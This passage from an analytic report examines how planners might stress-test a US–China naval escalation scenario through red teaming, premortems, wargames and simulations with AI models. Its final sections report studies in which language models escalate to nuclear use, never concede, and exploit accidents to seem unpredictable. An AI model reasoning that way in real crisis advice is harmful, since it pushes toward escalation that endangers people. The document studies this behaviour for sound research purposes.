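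Maas and colleagues doubt that swarms could soon cause a global catastrophe, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions. Countries that want to kill on that scale already have other weapons, and small drones have limited range and payload. They also cite a 2019 forecast of worldwide purchases of only about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. That forecast now looks far too low, since the Pentagon alone wants hundreds of thousands by 2027. But the drones would still have to reach a distant city and get past its defences, and Maas and colleagues are probably right that the link to nuclear weapons is the greater danger.

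Mass killing by drone swarms also fits the worked case poorly, because the fighting involves ships and bases, and neither government would gain anything by attacking a city this way. Analysts can exclude this ending and restore it if either country starts to stockpile long-range drones designed to kill large numbers of people.

### Evidence against the sequence

In *Disrupting Deterrence*, a study for the US Air Force, Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues (2022) examined how eight emerging technologies could affect deterrence over about 20 years. They found that a single technology typically helps deterrence fail but isn't the main cause, and that small improvements in capability are rarely if ever decisive. These findings are evidence against scenarios in which a better drone boat leads to war by itself. They saw more danger in combinations of technologies that worsen the familiar causes of failure,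 and thought that several forms of automation interacting would be very risky for stability. They also named Taiwan as one of two places where technology most realistically threatens American deterrence.

The worked case passes this test because it depends on a combination of jamming, autonomous return fire, a fabricated video, long-range missiles, fear and anger. However, Mazarr and colleagues did not try to estimate how likely such outcomes are, and they finished their research in 2020, before the full-scale war in Ukraine.

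History offers less support for the idea that a first incident would lead to a major war. In *Wars are not accidents*, Lin-Greenberg (2024) argues that wars nobody authorized are rare, and that rivals often find a way to back down. During the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and the United States did not retaliate. In January 2024, an Iranian-backed drone strike killed three American soldiers without starting a war between the United States and Iran. Iran's large missile and drone attack on Israel that April did not start a full-scale war either.

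Restraint did not last in the Middle East, where Israel attacked Iran in June 2025 and the United States began its own campaign in 2026. Earlier in the month the American campaign began, a US Navy jet shot down an Iranian drone approaching an aircraft carrier (Toropin and Amiri, 2026, *US shoots down Iranian drone approaching aircraft carrier*). But both wars began with deliberate decisions, which supports Lin-Greenberg's main point. The worked case is also consistent with it, since leaders authorize every step from the fifth onwards.

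Iran's 2019 shootdown of an American drone over the Strait of Hormuz is the closest match for the start of the worst-case scenario. The drone cost about $130 million, and Trump approved a strike on Iranian radars and missile batteries in response. He said he called it off ten minutes before it was due, after a general told him it would kill about 150 people, which he thought disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. Iran said it had chosen not to shoot down a nearby American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard. The incident shows that leaders can stop at the first step but may come close to escalating.

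Restraint after drone losses is little evidence of how a country will respond once people die, which happens after only seven minutes in the worked case. Countries have also shown restraint after deaths. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, and the Chinese pilot died. China held the American crew of 24 for 11 days, then released them after Washington sent a carefully worded letter of regret. Iran did not go to war with the United States after the *Vincennes* killed about 290 people, though eight years of fighting Iraq had exhausted it. Neither case involved a rival that had just lost 24 sailors to gunfire and could strike back at nearby bases.

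This evidence should lower the odds of the later steps more than those of the first shots. Suppose the reinforcement, the strike on Japan and the strike on China each have a 50% chance of following the previous step. The chance of all three is 12.5%. If leaders usually try to avoid escalation and each chance is only 20%, it falls to 0.8%. The strike on Japan needs the most scrutiny, because China would be choosing to attack two countries at once when it had less risky ways to punish the Americans at sea.

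## Using a red team to challenge the scenario

The people who wrote the worked case have spent months making each step look reasonable, so they are badly placed to notice the unreasonable ones, which is the red team's job. A wargame cannot replace the red team. Gerber (2026) points out in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* that a plan can do well in a wargame and still rest on a false assumption about logistics or allies.

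### Setting up the team

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (third edition, 2021) distinguishes between two groups that people often confuse. A red team examines its own side's plans and assumptions, while a red cell plays the adversary. The red team has to see the whole plan and the evidence behind it. The ministry wants the red cell to work without knowing its own side's intentions, if possible in a separate location, because a real adversary would not know them.

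A sponsor, usually the commander who will use the result, sets the question and gives the red team authority to pursue it. In the worked case, the question might be which assumption, if false, would most change the 2028 rules for uncrewed vessels. The ministry recommends four to eight members, ideally six, with a mix of experts and good analysts who do not know the subject. Indo-Pacific Command might choose a former ship's captain, a software tester, a lawyer, a China specialist who reads Chinese, and two outsiders.

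American joint guidance puts more weight on independence. Secrecy News' *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* (2016) quotes a non-binding doctrine note, *Command Red Team*, under which the team should be "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from the intelligence staff. Different people should also approve the two groups' work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff later added an appendix on red teams to *Joint Planning*, the main manual for planners. The British ministry warns, however, that planners may resent outsiders and that an unscrupulous sponsor can use them for "hatchet jobs".

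Timing matters because people defend a plan harder once they have briefed it to their superiors. The *Red Team Handbook* (latest edition, version 9.0) from the US Army's red-teaming school, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, places the assumptions check at the start of a project and the premortem just before the wargame. In the worked case, both have to happen before officials approve the rules in 2028.

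Finally, someone has to respond to the red team's findings. Gerber served on US Central Command's red team, which in 2013 challenged the command's planning assumptions that Afghan forces could hold off the Taliban after the international mission ended and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Planners accepted that both assumptions could be wrong, but they had no procedure for planning around the alternatives and were not required to show them to decision-makers. The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024. Gerber chose these two examples, so they do not show how often the team was wrong. She recommends presenting every finding to the commander and requiring planners to explain in writing why they set any aside.

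Indo-Pacific Command might struggle to find trained red-teamers. *Maximize Your Returns* (Oren, 2026) reports that the Army stopped funding its red-team school in October 2021 and spent the $2.5 million on other things. In September 2024, Oren found only 235 red-team positions across the active Army, the National Guard and the Reserve.

### Checking the key assumptions

In the Army's method, red team members write the scenario's main claim where everyone can see it, then list every premise, stated or not, that must be true for the claim to hold. For each premise, they ask how confident they are, what evidence they have, and what could make it false. They then draw lines between premises that depend on each other and start with the premise that has the most lines. The British version ends by rating each premise as supported, caveated or unsupported.

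For the worked case, part of the list might look like this:

| Premise | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| People keep control of nuclear weapons | Supported | Both governments have said so and have strong motives |
| Neither government wants a war | Caveated | The writers chose this, and it may not last once people die |
| Chinese vessels may return fire after losing contact | Caveated | Nobody outside China has seen the orders |
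| Russia and North Korea stay out for 72 hours | Caveated | Leaders have often misjudged who would join a war |
| Taiwan does nothing for 72 hours | Unsupported | Nobody noticed the premise |

The scope of the case includes Taiwan as an actor, but Taiwan does nothing in the timeline, even though the shooting starts off its coast. Its government would surely put its forces on alert, and might send warships out of port to protect them from missiles. Beijing could take this as proof that Taipei and Washington had planned the night's events together. Most of the later steps also depend on the assumption that Taiwan does nothing, because its actions affect how China interprets the American reinforcements.

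In the revised timeline, Taiwanese warships therefore leave port at 3:30 a.m. on Tuesday, before either leader has met his advisers. American planners now also have to agree with Taipei in advance on what an alert should look like.

### A premortem

In a premortem, a technique from the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. In the Army's version, they first spend several minutes writing down reasons on their own, so that junior officers don't wait to hear what senior officers think. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until they have run out. Nobody may criticize a reason at this stage, even by rolling their eyes. In the British version, the team also traces each cause back to a decision that the planners control.

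Suppose it is November 2030 and the rules that the command approved in 2028 have led to a war. One member writes that Beijing never believed the first shot was a mistake. The team works backwards:

1. Beijing did not believe the American account.
2. Washington offered no evidence for it in the first two days.
3. The navy refused to release the vessel's recordings, because they would reveal how its software works.
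4. The recordings mixed what the sensors had detected with how the software had classified it.
5. In 2028 the command specified recordings for its own engineers, and never asked for a version that it could show to outsiders.

The scenario's writers had assumed that officials could reverse the navy's refusal during the crisis. The premortem changes that assumption, because by Tuesday morning engineers might need a week to separate the harmless data from the secret data. In 2028, arranging that separation would have required only a line in a contract. The Army's last steps are to give each problem an owner and to keep the list for later reviews, so here one officer would become responsible for ensuring that the United States had a recording it could hand over.

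### Devil's advocacy

The Catholic Church created the office of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood. In the Army's version, the advocate takes a claim and makes the best possible case for its opposite, first from the planners' existing evidence and then from new evidence.

China's missile attack on Japan is the obvious step for the red team to challenge. The advocate argues that China began the crisis to control shipping to Taiwan, and that bringing the Japanese navy into the fight would make that much harder. China used no force after the 1999 embassy bombing or the 2001 collision, and this time it could sink the 36 remaining American uncrewed vessels instead of attacking Japan.

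The writers can reply that 36 machines may not seem a fair exchange for 24 sailors, and that Chinese military authors have described limited attacks as a way to deter an enemy. Neither argument is decisive, but the debate changes the assumption that missiles would be China's *first* response. In the revised case, China attacks the remaining vessels on Tuesday evening and strikes Japan only when the second American carrier keeps coming. If this lowers the chance of the strike from 50% to 25%, the chance that all three deliberate escalations happen falls from 12.5% to about 6%. The strike stays in the scenario because the case is meant to be severe.

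The British ministry advises against letting planners play devil's advocate on their own plan, and suggests rotating the role. It also warns that a half-hearted challenge is worse than none, because it leaves people more confident in a plan that nobody properly tested.

### Reasoning as the adversary

Mirror-imaging is the error of assuming that a rival thinks the way you do. The British ministry's example is Pearl Harbor. American officials knew that Japan's leaders considered an attack risky and doubted that Japan could win a long war. The officials concluded that Japan would not attack, because they would not have attacked in its place. But Japan's leaders expected the United States to negotiate rather than fight back.

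The ministry's remedy is a red cell that starts with what the adversary might do, then works back to its attitude and the conditions, beliefs, motives and values behind that attitude. The cell lists what would push the adversary towards an action and what would hold it back. Its members need to know the adversary's country well. CIMSEC's *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, by an official who led the enemy side in nine wargames over five years, stresses that the people playing the enemy must understand the intelligence record.

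One step of the worked case seems to reflect an American view that hotlines are for the moments when tensions are highest. The writers suggest that a Chinese officer could simply answer the American call at 2:40 a.m., but Chinese statements point to a different view. Tan Kefei, a defence ministry spokesman, said that China had declined the call after the 2023 balloon shootdown because Washington's conduct had not created the proper atmosphere for talks.

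*The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science that appeared in English in 2005, adds a second difference. Its editors separate a "first shot" in politics from a first shot in tactics. A country that violates China's sovereignty has fired the political one, and China may then fire the tactical one. With these sources, a red cell might rewrite the step like this:

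*Tuesday, 2:40 a.m., from Beijing.* American vessels have spent the summer interfering with lawful inspections off a Chinese island, and now they have killed 24 sailors. It matters little whose machine fired first tonight. If we take the call, Washington will announce that both sides are managing the incident together, as if both had caused it. Nobody may answer until the leadership has agreed on a position, and our silence until then shows how serious this is.

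The rewrite changes the assumption that a phone call could easily correct the mistake in the first few hours. Planners might do better with a written message that Chinese leaders can study before they reply. Confidence in this should be low, because the real reason may be simpler than the one a spokesman gives, such as that no officer had permission to talk.

Chinese officers can also mirror-image, or assume that their adversary thinks as they do. They may be doing this on Tuesday evening, when they interpret the approaching carrier as the start of an offensive.

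*Tuesday, 8:00 p.m., from Washington.* In March 1996, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, President Clinton sent two carrier groups, and the crisis ended without either side firing on the other. Sending a carrier is the cautious choice, since the other options involve bombing something. If we send nothing, Tokyo and Taipei will conclude that losing four drone boats was enough to make us leave.

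China drew another lesson from 1996, and spent the next decades building missiles to keep American carriers away. A planner who knows both lessons will not expect sending a carrier to calm Chinese leaders. American red cells can still only imitate Chinese reasoning, so it would help to show Chinese scholars an unclassified version of the scenario. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* similarly includes an American perspective from one author and a Chinese perspective from another.

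### Team B

A red team can also make a threat estimate worse. In 1976, after Albert Wohlstetter and others complained that forecasts were too low, the CIA let three panels of outside critics write rival estimates of Soviet strategic forces from the same secret evidence that its own analysts used. The name Team B now usually refers to the panel on Soviet aims, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. That panel accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, arguing that American analysts thought nobody could win a nuclear war and wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders agreed.

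The accusation had some merit, since Soviet officers did write about fighting and winning such a war. But the panel's own estimates were poor. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was about 235. When it found no evidence of a Soviet system for detecting submarines without sound, it suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst, later judged that nearly all of the panel's criticisms had been wrong, and that its specific corrections always made the threat look bigger. A 1989 CIA review found that the agency's own estimates from 1974 to 1986 had also repeatedly exaggerated how fast Soviet forces would modernize.

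The panel's mandate probably caused much of the damage. Its task was to see whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were more threatening than the official estimates held, and its members already believed they were. Nobody set up another panel to argue that the estimates overstated the threat. In 1978 a Senate committee criticized the panel for representing only one segment of opinion.

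Indo-Pacific Command could give the same evidence to two small teams. One would argue that most of the 60 Chinese vessels can keep fighting under jamming, and the other that few can. If neither team finds evidence on a point, the staff should record it as unknown.

### Millennium Challenge 2002

The American military's most famous red-team exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, went wrong because the organizers promised the opposing commander freedom to choose his own tactics and then withdrew it. The exercise cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people. In its scenario, set in 2007, an American force faced a country that most participants took to be Iraq or Iran. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the opposing side.

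The Americans began with an ultimatum whose demands included surrender. Van Riper expected an attack to follow, so he struck first, with missiles from land, aircraft and merchant ships and with boats full of explosives. Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge* that the attack sank 19 American ships, including an aircraft carrier. Van Riper thought the attack took five or ten minutes.

The controllers refloated the fleet. Later they forbade Van Riper's side to fire on American transport aircraft, and told it to put its air defences in the open, where the Americans could destroy them. He gave up command after six days.

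Van Riper's own account, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), became public only in 2024, when the National Security Archive (2024) drew attention to it. He lists the limits on his side and rates how much each would distort the results. The controllers counted only four American ships as destroyed, and he says they based that number on how many ships the Americans needed to continue. They had one fair technical point, since a fault in the simulation had kept American missiles from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. But when an expert removed every hit by those air-launched missiles, only one ship was saved. Under one version of the night-time rules, the Americans could start a fight and Van Riper's forces could not. He rated other limits, including the unrealistic news coverage, as minor, which makes the rest of his list more believable.

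The organizers had a serious defence. Congress had ordered the exercise, and the real troops waiting at several bases had only 36 hours for their part, a forced landing. General Buck Kernan, who ran the command responsible, said that he "didn't have a lot of choice" and told Van Riper that a real enemy would never have behaved that way. Kernan's deputy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff both denied that the exercise was rigged. But Kernan admitted that he regretted promising "free play", and the command later acknowledged in its own 752-page report that the controllers had scripted the ending to ensure an American victory.

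Kernan's reasons justify restarting the game, because thousands of soldiers could not practise a landing from sunken ships, but not telling reporters afterwards that the exercise had validated all 11 concepts under test. His complaint that the enemy was out of character also assumed that he already knew how the enemy would think, which the exercise could have tested.

Zenko still considers the exercise highly useful. B. B. Bell, the American commander who lost the fleet, called it a "eureka" moment and estimates that he later had at least 20 red teams set up. A staff testing the worked case can keep that benefit by agreeing beforehand that the first result counts and will go into the report. If the Chinese side sinks every American vessel in the first hour, the staff may start again, but the report will still include that loss.

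### What experiments have found

In experiments by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington (1989), people who treated an outcome as certain gave more reasons for it, but the researchers did not check whether the reasons were right. Klein relied on these experiments when he wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but they did not show this.

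Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a more direct test in 2010. They asked 178 people to evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Some did a premortem, while others criticized the plan in more ordinary ways or not at all. The premortem lowered people's confidence in the plan the most. The researchers did not measure how good the plan was, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence was an improvement.

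Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that groups came up with more original ideas when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. A red team should therefore include at least one member who sincerely doubts the scenario.

People who only imagine themselves in an adversary's position have predicted its decisions poorly. Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong (2011) gave students disguised descriptions of nine real conflicts and asked what each party would decide. Naval postgraduate students who tried to imagine themselves in the parties' positions were right 31% of the time and less experienced students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of students played the parties and negotiated with each other, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time. This is a good reason to follow the red cell's written work with a game.

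Intelligence agencies also teach structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures meant to counter bias. In one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts score each piece of evidence against every explanation. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested it on 50 intelligence analysts and found that those who had learned the technique were slightly less accurate than those who had not. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts worked much better, reducing the average error by 61%.

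This is very little evidence on which to base a military practice. The studies are few and mostly small, many participants were students, and the problems were far simpler than a war. No study followed real military plans to see whether red teaming improved them. Oren instead offers historical cases, such as the 1989 invasion of Panama, which he thinks red teaming helped, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he thinks it could have improved. Neither judgment can be tested, because nobody can know how the invasion would have gone with a different planning staff.

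A red team of six people for a few weeks costs very little compared with a fleet of 40 vessels, so weak evidence may be enough to justify one. The command could also collect better evidence by asking each planner for new probability estimates just before and just after the red team reports, in addition to those it collects before anyone reads the scenario. The averages would be more accurate than most individual estimates, and the changes would show which findings had persuaded anyone.

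## Playing the scenario with experts and with AI models

At the end of the worked case, China moves missile launchers out of their garrisons to protect them, but American analysts misread the move and warn that China may be preparing a nuclear attack. That mistake was part of the script, but in July 2014 a group of players in Washington made a similar one without a script.

The Long Term Strategy Group's *Regional Net Assessment* (2014) describes a war game that the firm ran under a Pentagon contract. Teams representing the United States, China and Japan played for eight hours to simulate about three weeks in 2020. In the scenario, Chinese troops had just seized two Japanese islands overnight. The Chinese team sent some of its DF-31 intercontinental missiles out of their garrisons to keep them safe. When the American team learned that the missiles were moving, it concluded that China was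 signalling its resolve, and sent ballistic missile submarines to sea. Later the Chinese team did want to send a nuclear signal, and moved its own missile submarines into the Bohai Sea. The American team received no intelligence about this move and missed the signal.

### What a game adds to a written scenario

Whoever writes a scenario knows what every side intends, but teams in a wargame know only their own plans and what the umpires let them see, so misunderstandings can arise that nobody planned. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that games are probably more realistic than surveys because decisions have consequences, and that much of their value lies in how and why players decide. If the staff record only who fired at whom, they will lose most of what the game could teach them.

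The 2014 game is also a rough precedent for two earlier steps of the worked case, the Chinese strike on Japan and the American strike on China. The Chinese team deliberately avoided hitting American forces, but did not realize that its missile attack was already enough to bring the United States into the war. The Japanese team tried to hit a Chinese aircraft carrier, mainly because it needed a political victory. The American team later struck the Chinese mainland, which was the Chinese team's red line. By the end, most participants doubted that the two sides could have found a way out of the conflict.

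But this was a single game, and it began with an invasion that had killed at least 500 Japanese people. The players were the firm's staff, academics and military officers. The result shows that informed people can misread a protective move, but it doesn't show how often they would.

Games are also a poor way to find out how well a weapon works, because the designers have to supply that information. Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues changed the rules and combat statistics of a commercial board game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Any advantage autonomous vehicles have in such a game depends partly on the numbers the designers chose.

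### Choices in the design

Designers have to decide how much freedom to give the players. With free moves, players can do things the designers never considered, as the opposing commander did in Millennium Challenge 2002. But every game then takes its own course, which makes it hard to tell why two games ended differently. If the designers script one side, every team faces the same events and the staff can compare their decisions, but players cannot change what the scripted side does.

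Repetition matters because a single play can easily miss an important outcome. Suppose China would strike Japan in 25% of plays of the worked case. There is a 75% chance that the strike won't occur in one play, but only a 6% chance that it won't occur in any of ten. Few games are played that many times. An exception is a nuclear crisis game that Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University designed in 2018. According to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, it has been played 115 times, and its players have included former heads of state, foreign ministers and senior NATO officers.

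To find out what causes a decision, designers can randomly assign teams to different versions of the game. If half the teams play under one rule for autonomous weapons and half under another, any difference between the two groups' decisions should come from the rule or from chance. With enough teams, chance is unlikely to explain a large difference.

Deciding who plays China may be the hardest choice. Most of these games take place in the United States with mainly American players, who may assume that Chinese leaders think as they do. The role-playing experiments described earlier did not test whether Americans can play Chinese generals well. A staff could use several China teams with different backgrounds, including specialists from other Asian countries. If all the teams make the same decision, it is less likely to reflect one group's prejudice.

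### RAND's game of thinking machines

In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), RAND reported on a game in which China, the United States and its allies had all fielded autonomous systems in large numbers. An account from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives the moves:

1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack to cut a Chinese carrier off from its AI decision-support system, with little effect because the carrier was not very modern.
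2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy. China only watched.
3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in the move, and it failed.
4. China turned to submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship.
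5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, the first people to die.
6. China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew after losing people. China declared victory and the game ended, but the American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation emphasizes two other causes: the Americans could not understand the moves that China's AI had suggested, and attacking uncrewed targets seemed to carry little risk. In its account, people appear to have had time to think about targeting the cargo ship, the drones and the submarine. That matters for the American rules in the worked case, because slower weapons would do little to stop commanders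 from treating uncrewed vessels as safe targets.

The game also complicates the earlier idea that governments react mildly when they lose a machine. The United States and Japan did not kill anyone over the cargo ship, but they abandoned that restraint after losing their aircraft as well. Restraint may weaken with repeated losses, which would make the tenth sunken drone boat more dangerous than the first.

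Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much their systems could do without a person, much as a government might put troops on alert. But a rival cannot easily see a software setting, and may not believe an announcement about it. The Chinese team did not react to the missile defences, which suggests that the signal was weak, though the team may have preferred to wait. RAND also found that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones.

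According to the Sasakawa account, RAND thought escalation was least likely when people make the decisions and machines are exposed to attack, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. The American and Japanese side was closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. The drawback of the safer arrangement was that the Americans and Japanese spent much of the game reacting to China.

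### Does it matter what a rival's AI can do?

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two exercises from early 2023 that gave players less freedom in order to make a controlled comparison. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised an invented country, Green, whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple. CSIS randomly assigned them to two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other learned that Purple had such capabilities but not how it used them.

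Purple followed a script, though the players did not know it. After an initial standoff, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base, then attacked Green's satellites, radars, airfields and ports. Designers call this a "1.5-sided" game because only one side makes decisions.

The two groups differed in the third round, when the group that knew less about Purple's AI chose a heavier conventional response. Its members argued that a sharp escalation might force Purple to stop. The groups did not differ significantly in how they first responded, which parts of Purple's military network they wanted to attack, or how they judged the risk of nuclear war.

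CSIS takes the lack of differences in the first round as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but the game's design does not support such a broad conclusion. The game varied what people knew about a rival's AI, while Purple had AI in both groups and no machine ever opened fire by itself. A flash war could not have happened in this game, so planners cannot use its absence to judge how likely one is.

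The one statistically significant difference needs similar caution. CSIS made at least six comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% test is 1 − 0.95<sup>6</sup>, or 26%. The 29 players also discussed the crisis in groups, so their opinions were not independent. The result is still worth testing again, because it suggests that keeping a fleet's software secret could lead to a heavier attack on it.

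### The Stanford experiment

In the human experiment closest to the worked case, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024, *Human vs. Machine*) recruited 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds and divided them into 48 teams. Each team played the deputies of senior American officials and had to advise the president during a crisis set in 2026.

The Hoover Institution's briefing slides, *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation*, describe the scenario. The United States promises Taiwan new missiles, and China responds with exercises that resemble an invasion. An American carrier group sails towards the Taiwan Strait, where boats from China's maritime militia, a force of fishing vessels that works with the navy, manoeuvre dangerously close to it. Militia members fire light weapons at an American helicopter without hurting anyone. The American crews are overworked, and their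 existing defences cannot respond fast enough to the growing number of threats.

The carrier group's commander asks to switch on a new AI system that links the defences of all its ships. It can select targets for a person to approve, or select targets and fire without approval. It is 25–30% more effective when fully autonomous, because it can engage threats faster. The system has passed its tests but has never operated in a crisis. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation.

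The researchers randomly varied the system's accuracy and the crew's training. Some teams read that the system had assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time in tests, and others read 95–99%. Some had a crew with mostly basic, computer-based training, and others had a crew trained thoroughly under similar conditions. The teams then chose from seven orders, which ranged from firing at any Chinese vessel that came close to holding fire in all circumstances.

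In the second move, the president had switched the system on, whatever the team had recommended. Three days later, an American destroyer connected to it fired on militia boats and killed Chinese fishermen. Some teams learned that China had condemned the attack but called for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn. Others learned that Xi had secretly said the time was ripe to take Taiwan, and that China was moving to control the surrounding sea and airspace. The teams could respond with measures such as diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations or an attack.

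Neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on what the human teams recommended. China's posture did affect their response.

### What a null result can show

The accuracy result is surprising because the difference was large. If the system assessed 200 objects, as in the attack described earlier, it would make 2 to 10 mistakes at 95–99% accuracy and 30 to 60 at 70–85%. Any plan that relies on testing to keep weapons safe would have a serious problem if officials ignored that difference.

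But "no detectable effect" can also mean that the experiment was too small to detect one. Suppose the 48 teams are split into two groups of 24 and that better accuracy makes teams more willing to let the system fire by itself. The table shows roughly how often an experiment would detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The percentages are illustrative.

| Share choosing automatic fire, with low and high accuracy | Chance of detection with 24 teams in each group | Chance of detection with 100 teams in each group |
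|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 10% | 29% |
| 40% and 60% | 28% | 81% |
| 30% and 70% | 81% | over 99% |

The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a huge effect of accuracy, but only weak evidence against a moderate one. The game did detect an effect of China's posture, but the designers made the two versions of China about as different as they could, so this doesn't show that the game could detect a smaller effect.

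If the teams really did ignore the system's accuracy, they may have distrusted the test figures, which would be sensible for a system that had never faced an enemy. They may also have planned to keep a person in charge of firing and thought that person would catch the mistakes. The command could distinguish between these explanations by asking teams to write down how many wrongful shots they expected.

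Lamparth and colleagues also found that human teams behaved fairly consistently. The chance of aggressive action in the second move was 94% after aggressive choices in the first and 65% after restrained ones. But they define "aggressive" very broadly, so these figures do not mean that most teams wanted a war. The definition includes military action to preserve the status quo, and even an order that leaves both targeting and firing to people.

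### The same crisis from China's side

In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, the journalist Keating (2026) describes taking part in a version of the scenario in autumn 2025 with the roles reversed, so that China had the AI defence system. Keating played one of the senior generals who advise Xi, alongside Washington staffers and China specialists. The system had reached 95% accuracy in tests, and every group chose to keep a person in the loop. The system still malfunctioned and killed American service members.

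The unanimous choice is encouraging, but it came from American professionals playing Chinese generals. Real Chinese generals would face political pressures that a one-morning exercise cannot reproduce.

The script also made the weapon misfire in both versions whatever the players decided, so neither game can show whether a stricter rule would have prevented the deaths, which is the most useful question for Indo-Pacific Command. The designers reasonably wanted every team to face the same accident, but a game meant to help choose between rules has to let the rules affect the chance of an accident.

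### AI players in 2024

AI models can play a crisis hundreds of times in the time it takes to gather one team of experts. The results from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest because the models are long out of date. Lamparth and colleagues gave their game to three OpenAI models and told them to imitate teams of human players. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the humans did, while GPT-4 matched the humans this closely on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9. The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other. Describing them all as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices.

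In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let five models write their own recommendations for a similar crisis. The same model often gave substantially different advice when asked again. For most models, rewording the question without changing its meaning could cause more variation than the randomness built into their answers.

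AI is not always more aggressive than people in war games. In a game at George Mason University, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI version of the US National Security Council was more cautious than the human version, and China invaded Taiwan in the AI's run. The human council declined to defend two outlying groups of islands, but China backed down after the council sent ships through its blockade and warned that it regarded an attack on an American satellite as an act of war. One comparison cannot show that caution caused the invasion, but a staff should check what the rival does next before scoring restraint as a success.

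### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other in a simulated crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the early Cold War, in 21 games totaling 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its rival's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options on an escalation ladder that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

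Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more severe. The game disclosed the accident to that model but showed its rival only the action. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which they did 6.9% of the time. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and twice GPT-5.2 chose a slightly lower step that an accident escalated to all-out war.

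GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It was restrained and lost every game without one, but won 75% of its games with one, often by escalating sharply near the end. Only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Staff who play the worked case should still avoid telling players that it ends after 72 hours, because people who know when the game will stop may also take a large risk just before the end.

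The scoring may largely explain why the models did not concede. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won, so conceding was usually a bad move. Payne suggests instead that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they may treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Scoring cannot be the whole explanation, since GPT-5.2 often stayed restrained while it was losing. Repeating the tournament with a heavy penalty for nuclear use and a reward for ending the crisis would test how much the scoring matters.

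The accidents are more directly useful for the worked case, even though the designers set their frequency. Some models tried to exploit their own accidents. GPT-5.2, for example, reasoned that an unintended escalation had opened a "'madman' window", because its rival might now think GPT-5.2 would do anything. The worked case assumes that Washington wants Beijing to believe the first shot was a mistake. A government might instead leave its rival unsure, hoping to frighten it into backing down. The scenario's writers had missed this move, and it passes the plausibility test because leaders have tried to appear unpredictable before.

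### The August 2026 benchmark

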